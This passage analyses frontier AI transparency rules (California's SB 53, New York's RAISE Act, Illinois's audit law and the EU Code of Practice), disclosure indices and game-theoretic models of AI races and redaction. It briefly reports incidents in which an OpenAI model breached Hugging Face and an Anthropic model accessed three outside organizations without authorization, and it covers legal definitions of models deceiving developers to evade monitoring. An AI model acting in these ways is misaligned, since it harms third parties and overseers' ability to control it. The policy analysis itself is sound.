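These restrictions are easier to defend individually than together. Downstream providers don't need the exact number of parameters, and nobody should post a collection of working jailbreaks. But the European form has no column for the public, the code only encourages developers to consider publishing their answers, and the Forum's exchanges are confidential. Journalists, academics and citizens of countries without a large AI developer have to rely on system cards and other documents companies choose to publish, and on what officials and evaluators are free to tell them.

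Developers have a strong reason to tailor what they disclose to each audience when the details would help someone cause harm. The reason is weaker when the details would only help a rival, and weaker still when they would embarrass the company. A developer that decides alone what each audience sees can easily cite safety when its real motive is to avoid competition or embarrassment. To guard against this, the UK government suggests that companies adopt written policies on what they will publish, share with governments or withhold, and that an independent panel of experts from several fields oversee those policies. It also warns that overly strict rules could lead companies to withhold too much.

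An easier safeguard is to publish the questions even when the answers are confidential. Anyone can read the blank European form and see that the AI Office may ask for a model's training computation to two significant figures. A journalist can then ask the AI Office whether it has ever requested that number.

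## What do the laws require developers to disclose?

Three American states and the European Union have turned some voluntary disclosures into legal duties. California was the first state to do so. In 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended greater transparency, third-party evaluations and whistleblower protections. The legislature then passed SB 53, which a State Assembly committee called "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. New York and Illinois later copied most of SB 53's text.

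### Who has to comply in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can pass the threshold by continuing to train an existing model. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

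Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish a framework and summarize their risk assessments. The statute's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

Outsiders can't always tell which models the law covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites May 2026 estimates that put only three models above 10²⁶ operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. None of these is Anthropic's, yet Anthropic publishes a framework to comply with SB 53. Such estimates can miss models whose developers keep their computing power secret, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish it. By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, taking into account whether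 outsiders could verify who is covered.

The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition excludes biased hiring decisions and bad medical advice, however many people they affect.

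### What California's developers publish

A large developer's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of third parties, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal deployment. The law doesn't specify where thresholds should be or how strong safeguards must be, but the developer must comply with the framework it publishes.

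A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This partly answers the complaint by Stelling and colleagues that outsiders cannot tell a weakened commitment from a sensible adaptation. But the statute sets no standard for the justification, and the developer can publish it after the change takes effect.

Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. For smaller frontier developers, half a page might be enough. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and any other steps they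 took under the framework.

A system card that contains this information satisfies the requirement. The law therefore has little effect on the length of cards from companies that already publish hundreds of pages, though it makes false statements in those cards riskier for them. It has more effect on large developers that would prefer to publish nothing. The law requires only summaries, so a report could still omit the sample questions, the number of test runs and the human baselines that McCaslin and colleagues recommend.

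### What only California officials see

A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use. Instead, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. The statute doesn't list what the summary must contain, so it could leave out most of what Charnock and colleagues want to know. Only officials with a specific need can see the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

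Developers also have 15 days to tell the office about a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
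- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit such deception.

This definition is narrow. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would have to report the theft under the first item only if someone died or was hurt. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July would probably qualify only under the last item, if at all. That item might cover a model that deceived OpenAI to escape its controls but not one that only found a vulnerability in the network.

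The law's whistleblower rules could help reveal some of the missing information. They protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when those employees tell the Attorney General or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The legislature used a wider definition of an incident for these rules, which includes theft of model weights that leads to property loss. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and update them monthly on any investigation.

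### Redactions and false statements

Under SB 53, a developer may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The law does not require the developer to send the original to the state, although the Attorney General could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

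The ban on materially false or misleading statements covers what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest and reasonable mistake in a risk assessment should not lead to a fine.

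Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. For a company that barely qualifies as large, each penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) defines catastrophic risk and large developers as California's law does, and requires much the same framework and transparency report. But it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which gives the state a better argument against a vague framework.

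New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or have enough facts to reasonably believe so, which means they can't wait until they have finished investigating. They must send their internal-use summaries at least every three months unless the state agrees to a longer interval. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contact details every two years, and share the cost of administering the law. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's law has no whistleblower protections of its own, which CSIS regards as a missed opportunity.

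The biggest difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules. The office can consider requiring developers to report or publish more, including information about what happened after an incident. In California, the legislature would have to pass another law to make most such changes.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 and became the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). These later duties include publishing a framework and hiring an auditor (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

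The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer and must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. State officials can request the report, but the developer can redact that copy too, so the auditor may see more than the state.

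An Illinois audit would show whether a company had broken its own rules, which people usually cannot tell from reading its framework, but not whether those rules were strict enough. Illinois also calls for the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, as Mamirov and colleagues had proposed for a wider set of facts. But it does not prescribe common fields, so two companies' files could still be hard to compare.

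### The European Union's Model Report

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American laws do. According to CSIS, basic duties on documentation and copyright begin at 10²³ operations. Heavier duties begin at 10²⁵, a tenth of the American threshold, and the AI Office can extend them to smaller models it considers a systemic risk. Developers with heavier duties must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

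The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice sets out specific steps for meeting these broad duties. Like the American laws, it requires a framework, and companies that sign the chapter give the AI Office an unredacted copy of theirs. They also send the office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they put a model on the European market, although they may sometimes send an interim report and follow it with the full version up to 15 working days later.

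The Model Report contains the results of the company's risk assessment and a detailed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also describes the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail. European officials should therefore learn what would have changed the company's decision for every new model the chapter covers. Mowshowitz could not find this information in Anthropic's card.

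European law entitles the public to much less information than officials receive. Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. European officials should therefore know far more about a model than Californian officials, but European law guarantees the public less than Californian law does. In practice, Europeans can read the documents that companies publish to comply with Californian law.

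The chapter also requires outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find qualified people. Industry objected that this went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework".

In Europe, the deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Companies could therefore have to report a serious theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt. The European code also covers large-scale manipulation and other risks to society that the American laws leave out.

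The main requirements compare as follows.

| Law | Process-level | Model-specific | Government-only | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Framework on ten subjects; justification for material changes | Transparency report by release; large developers add risk summaries | Internal-use summaries, normally quarterly; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions; anonymized incident data from 2027 |
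| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar framework, "in detail"; ownership statement every two years | As in California | Internal-use summaries, normally quarterly; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 in imminent danger | As in California, but incident data from 2028; list of large developers |
| Illinois's Act (from January 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | Similar framework; annual audit; annual ownership statement | As in California, with machine-readable risk summaries | Internal-use summaries, normally quarterly; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 in imminent danger | As in California, but incident data by 2029; audit report with redactions; list of large developers |
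| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026) | Safety and security framework | Model Report; answers on the Model Documentation Form | Unredacted frameworks and Model Reports; incident reports within two to 15 days | Summaries of frameworks and Model Reports where necessary; summary of training data |

### How far Europe has gone in enforcing its rules

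The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after developers had to start complying. It can now request documents, demand access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission can also fine companies for false, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests.

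In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't sufficient. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release.

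More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but many had published little or nothing. Euractiv's account suggests that developers disclose little under a legal duty to publish until someone enforces it.

The Commission had already been talking to some of the leading companies and did not send the August safety questions to everyone. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that by October the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests about incidents that summer. The incidents were OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Officials had decided that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient.

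Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. OpenAI's model was unreleased, which is a likely difficulty because the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market. If the Act does not apply until a model is on the market, it has the same weakness as any scheme that depends on release, and the EU would have less legal authority over internal use than California does.

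The procedure for fines was also unfinished. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules from October under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. The Commission's known enforcement steps between August and October were requests for information. It may take years to find out how regulators and courts interpret the Act.

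### Proposals for a federal law

The United States has no federal law that requires these disclosures. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed one that would require only the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card, and would make it illegal to lie about compliance. Anthropic suggested a threshold of roughly $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion in annual spending on research and capital. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed that September, has much the same structure but also requires incident reports. CSIS was surprised that Anthropic's proposal didn't include security requirements for model weights.

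The Trump administration wants a light national law that would override state rules. In December 2025 it ordered that a task force be created to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 it sent Congress its recommendations. Its position softened slightly after Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview in April. The White House considered requiring a government review of models before release, but its June order made the review voluntary. By then the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. These agreements may give officials more useful evidence than a published summary, but companies have no general legal duty to take part.

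A Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would be much tougher than a disclosure law. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the September 2026 bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, the fine for a 30-day violation could reach $7.5 million.

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden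 some state laws, though Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress displaced the state laws without imposing equivalent duties, the frameworks, incident reports and Illinois audits could become voluntary again. All three states already have a less drastic way to reduce duplication: they can let developers satisfy state rules on incident reports by meeting an equivalent or stricter federal standard. Illinois would also require that standard to include independent audits.

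### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters of laws like SB 53 see them as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, society may have no protection against serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices while requiring them to disclose evidence that officials can check. Since working on the report, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, an adviser to OpenAI, and another contributor to the California office that receives the incident reports.

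*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours limited government, also argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic's safety policy went through five versions in about six months, which supports this argument because a legislature would struggle to amend a statute that often.

Critics object that these laws require companies to say what they intend to do but don't require them to be safe. A large developer could adopt xAI's old, lax limit on dishonest answers and comply with that part of its framework as long as its model's rate of dishonest answers stayed below the limit. A company with a stricter framework would face a greater risk of a fine, because the law penalizes companies for breaking their commitments but not for setting them too low.

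Seven weeks after Hochul signed the final version of New York's law, its sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, introduced a bill to set minimum standards for frameworks. According to Legilist's *S 10456* (2026), the standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill has been in committee since May. It would address the critics' main objection, but officials would have to decide how much risk is reasonable with very little data on how often these systems fail.

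CSIS finds that American states, the EU and industry proposals now agree on the basics: a published framework, risk assessments and safeguards. That agreement is weaker evidence for the approach because many of the same people and companies helped shape each version. Rishi Bommasani, for example, was a co-author of the California Report and vice-chair of the EU working group on transparency. CSIS describes the shared measures as a minimum that everyone could accept.

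The case for starting with disclosure is reasonable, but California's law collects too little evidence for regulators to learn as much as they could. Its definition of an incident leaves out most near misses and many thefts, the events a regulator could learn from before a disaster. Singer and colleagues also conclude that California must make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and that it needs stronger independent evaluation. New York's new office could fill part of this gap by using its power to add reporting requirements. To turn the evidence into safety standards, a legislature would still have to write them into law.

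## What do developers leave out, and why?

Developers mostly decide for themselves what to publish beyond the legal minimum. The broadest measure of what they leave out is an index that researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Berkeley have run since 2023. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on what they had disclosed about themselves and their main models. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build on. The companies range from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to smaller firms such as Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses.

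### How much is missing

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. They cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and what happens after release. One is whether the company discloses how much computing power the final training run used. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company then saw its scores and could correct or add to the evidence. This stage raised the average score by nearly ten points.

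Even so, the average was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35. Companies disclosed least about these subjects:

| Subject | Average share of points | Example of what was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Size and content of training data | 15% | Eight companies earned no points at all |
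| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% | No company gave detailed figures on the use of its main model |
| Computing power and environmental cost | 26% | Only IBM and Writer disclosed the computing power of the final training run |
| Sources of training data | 31% | Only IBM named the data it had licensed |
| Risks | 32% | Only IBM published a risk test that outsiders could repeat |

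No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions in its tests.

A high score does not mean that a company is especially open about catastrophic risk. Every indicator counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for disclosing its water use as for publishing the results of its risk tests. IBM's model was also small, costing an estimated total of about $10 million, and IBM had fewer dangerous capabilities to report than a frontier developer would.

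The fall since 2024 is hard to interpret because the researchers changed most of the index. They kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and adapted the rest, often making them stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point just for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation". The list of companies changed too. The four new companies averaged about 22 points, while the nine in both editions averaged about 49, so the change in companies may explain about half the fall.

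Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven lost points, including Mistral, which lost 37, and Meta, which lost 29. The other two, IBM and Writer, gained points. Wan and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2026, but its scores describe models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. They therefore predate California's SB 53 and the enforcement of Europe's rules.

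For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked each company to submit a report on all 100 indicators, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of them. Several revealed their computing power for the first time, and others clarified that they had not used human labour to create training data. The companies probably had no strong reason to withhold these facts, since they disclosed them when a university asked.

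The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when asked has since fallen from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that refused said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit a business with corporate customers, and a third said its staff were too busy. The researchers themselves compiled the reports on Anthropic and xAI.

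### Late and missing cards

A company can also delay publishing information until the model is already in use. Only four of the 13 companies in the index, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, tested their model's risks before release and published the results when they released the model.

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It said it had not yet published one because it considered the release experimental, and it published a short card about three weeks after the release. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July without a card and published one on 20 August. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and did not publish a system card for it, saying that it was not a frontier model.

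Google and OpenAI both relied on labels that they control. An experimental model can do as much harm as a finished one if enough people use it. Google told the index's researchers that it may release a model in stages, from internal tests to trusted testers and a small portion of users. A staged release is a sensible precaution, but it makes "at release" an ambiguous deadline.

A delay like xAI's could now violate California's SB 53. Disputes about timing continue over models with limited access, such as Mythos Preview.

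### Why silence ought to fail

Economists have a reason, called the unravelling argument, to expect companies to disclose information even when no law requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981.

Suppose four developers have safety scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100. Customers know the four scores, but not which developer has which. They pay more for a model they expect to be safer. A developer can prove its score or stay silent, but it cannot lie.

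If all four stay silent, customers expect each to have the average score, 50. The developers with 60 and 80 benefit from publishing, so they do. Customers now know that a silent developer has either 20 or 40, and expect 30. The developer with 40 therefore publishes as well. Only the developer with 20 is still silent, so customers can work out its score.

Several conditions have to hold for this to work, and frontier AI meets few of them:

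- **Publishing must cost nothing.** If it costs the equivalent of 15 points, the developers with 80 and then 60 still publish, but the developer with 40 would end up with 25 instead of the 30 that customers expect from a silent company. It stays silent, and customers cannot tell it from the developer with 20.
- **Customers must know that the developer has the information.** A company that never ran a test looks the same as one that ran it and hid a bad result.
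- **Customers must be able to verify and rank the information.** Safety has no single scale, and companies choose their own tests.
- **Customers must care about the risk.** A business may gain from a model that puts strangers in danger.
- **Customers must assume the worst about a silent company.** If they continue to expect 50, the developers with 20 and 40 both profit from silence.

The index gives some support to the theory that companies disclose more when their customers ask more questions. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, more than twice the average of the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, and so has more reason to ask about training data and tests. But Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39, and ChatGPT has become one of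 the world's most popular products even though OpenAI scored 35.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the last condition in the laboratory. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a more accurate guess, while the first player earned more for a higher one. In theory, the guesser should have treated silence as a sign of the lowest number.

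Players who knew a secret number tended to reveal it when it was high and hide it when it was low, but many guessers were not suspicious enough when a number was hidden. The players who knew the number predicted the guesses accurately on average, and those who expected higher guesses hid more, exploiting the mistake they foresaw. Guessers needed repeated feedback to become sceptical enough. AI customers rarely get such feedback, because nobody tells them what a missing test would have shown.

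An article on VoxEU, a site where economists summarize their research, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". For AI, a regulator or consumer group could list the tests that each company has not reported. Readers would notice an omission more easily in such a list than in a 300-page card.

### Attackers, competitors and courts

Developers have the strongest reason to withhold information when it would help someone cause harm. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. As Ding (2026) recounts in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Anthropic did not publish the details of unfixed flaws but passed them on through a coordinated process. This let it warn the public without giving attackers instructions. The reason for withholding such details weakens with time, since a flaw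 is much less useful to attackers once most people have installed the fix.

Companies sometimes apply the argument too widely. A developer might say that any description of its security would help thieves steal its model. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their model weights had published nothing about how they did so. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the index had disclosed their measures against theft. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for silence on other questions. Wan and colleagues judged that disclosing this level of detail did little or no harm to security.

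Protecting trade secrets, such as details of training data and computing power, matters a great deal to companies but is a weaker reason for withholding information from the public's point of view. IBM still earned every point for disclosing the resources behind its model, and broke down the $10 million cost into $4 million for data and $2 million each for preliminary experiments, the final training run and later training. But IBM had less to lose than a company trying to build the most capable model, and the companies whose models probably required the most computing power disclosed the least about it.

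The secrecy argument does not explain every gap. Rivals would learn very little from the percentage of test questions that also appeared in the training data. Developers may be more likely to leave it out to avoid embarrassment, because customers could learn that an impressive score meant less than it seemed.

Lawsuits give companies another reason to say little about training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and a detailed list of books and websites could help other authors sue. Disclosing a known risk can also increase a company's liability if someone is later hurt. All 13 companies in the index published their terms of use, which can help them defend themselves in court. Legal advice therefore seems to affect both what companies publish and what they withhold.

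Fear of liability is a poor reason to redact information because the redaction may harm people who have a valid legal claim. It is still a difficult problem for lawmakers, because a company that faces more lawsuits after testing for a danger than after ignoring it has a reason not to test. A law could reduce this problem by requiring companies to run the test as well as disclose the results.

### Could openness make a race more dangerous?

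Another argument developers have for secrecy is that news of one company's progress could make others hurry and neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a version of this worry mathematically.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is set at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. If the AI works, it is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

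Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap of Δ. The runner-up can win only if its safety is more than Δ below the leader's. That extra risk is worth taking only if the leader's safety is above Δ/e, so the leader reduces its safety to Δ/e to stay in front. If e is 1 and the gap is 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If the gap is larger than e, the leader can be completely safe.

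When teams know only their own capability, a strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway. Weak teams take more risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot and rivalry is fierce (µ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
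| Skill matters little and rivalry is milder (µ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Total ignorance is the safest case in both rows, which is the paper's best-known result. But redaction cannot produce total ignorance, because developers test their own models and know roughly what they can do. The realistic choice is between private and public knowledge. Making that knowledge public raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the first row but lowers it from 78% to 67% in the second. Armstrong and colleagues point out this exception, and add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust needed for an agreement.

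The model also excludes luck, since the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relaxed this assumption for a race between two states. In their version, a lead only improves the odds of winning, and how much it does so depends on how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.5, a team wins 62% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and more than 99% if it is 10.

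Rivals that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge of rivals' positions is usually safer than private knowledge. It is unclear how decisive the race between AI companies is. Leading developers have overtaken one another repeatedly, which suggests that a small lead does little to determine who wins, but a company that automated AI research first might be much harder to catch.

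Both models treat the race as a single choice, but real companies can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. It assumes that safety research advances at a fixed rate and that the danger grows as the best AI model gets further ahead of that research. Both companies may hold back if each expects the other to start racing as soon as it detects cheating.

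Secrecy weakens this threat. Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, and a company can hide a new model for six months. By racing in secret, it can gain a lead of three months' development at full speed before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of danger, companies can therefore keep holding back only if the delay before a rival discovers a new model is short enough. If the danger is low, both companies race whatever they know, and if it is very high, each has reason to hold back even when it cannot observe the other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay.

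### When the news is a warning

These models concern knowledge of capabilities, but a company may also reveal its capabilities by warning about a danger. Ding models a developer that finds evidence of a danger. If it warns the public, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival may conclude that the developer has made progress and speed up its own work. In this model, the most advanced developers have the most to lose by giving a warning, so they stay silent more often.

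In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced developers that find a danger publish a warning, compared with 28% of other developers that do, and a warning makes the rival speed up 61% of the time. A larger reward for warnings raises the shares that publish to 33% and 50%, but the rival then speeds up after every warning, and the overall risk of an accident is higher than if nobody could issue warnings. A modest reward would have reduced that risk.

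Adding a confidential channel that the rival cannot see works better, even though it protects people slightly less than a public warning does. Nearly a third of developers of both kinds now report the danger. The rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in practice.

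This works only if the channel excludes competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement instead shares information among its members, the companies most likely to speed up. A government testing institute would fit the model better, as long as it did not leak.

There is limited evidence that such news speeds up competitors. Ding cites OpenAI's report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows a company reacting quickly to a rival's progress, but in response to a rumour about mathematics rather than a safety report. Public records do not show whether Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's release plans.

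A laboratory study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), found that participants' position in a simulated race influenced how much risk they took. Those who had fallen behind and wanted to recover were drawn to unsafe development, even when it put them in substantial danger. This result comes from exploratory analyses and needs confirmation. Racing may also cause secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues, and secrecy would make public debate about the risks harder.

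Fear of a race can therefore justify delaying or limiting some public news about a company's progress, especially a sudden advance in an unreleased model, but not hiding it from officials. It also can't justify withholding information that reveals nothing about progress, such as how often staff ignored a safety alert.

### A test for redactions

A company deciding whether to remove a passage could ask who gains from the redaction, who could be harmed by it, whether a summary would give those people what they need, and who outside the team that wants the redaction will check the decision.

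| Information | Who gains from silence | Who could be harmed by silence | Would a summary do? | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions for getting past a biological safeguard | The public | Users of other models with the same flaw | Yes, if it gives the type of flaw and whether the company has fixed it | A government testing institute |
| Exact computing power used in training | The company | Researchers and officials trying to predict what models can do | Often, if it gives the order of magnitude | A regulator that has the exact figure |
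| Books and websites in the training data | The company | Authors who may have a legal claim | No, because each author needs to know about specific works | A court or copyright regulator |
| A safety result that is worse than the previous model's | The company | Customers and anyone the model could hurt | Only if it includes the result | An outside evaluator |
| A sudden advance in an unreleased model | The company, and perhaps the public if rivals would hurry | People who need time to prepare | For a short period, if officials have the details | A government body that does not share them with rivals |

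If withholding details benefits the public and a summary meets most of the need, the company should redact them. If withholding benefits only the company, it should have to show that a competitor could use the information, and embarrassment should never be a sufficient reason. When publication might help some readers and harm others, as with a sudden advance, the company should give the full account to a body that can weigh the benefit against the harm and set a date for publishing more.

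The last question matters most because a company can answer the others in its own favour. SB 53 requires developers to explain their redactions, but a reader cannot tell whether a "trade secret" label is accurate. Checking that requires an outside reviewer with access to the full text, which METR had for Anthropic's Risk Report.

Reviewing a company's redactions still won't reveal documents it never wrote for publication. Ding suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold a confidential log of developers' tests to compare with the warnings they publish. If a company ran ten tests for dangerous capabilities and published only the six with reassuring results, the log would also show the other four.

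## How can outsiders tell whether a disclosure is true?

An unredacted document can still be misleading. Suppose a developer publishes a promise to monitor every training run. Outsiders can ask about accuracy (whether the monitoring system exists and works as the company claims), compliance (whether staff had it switched on for every run) and effectiveness (whether the monitoring prevented harm).

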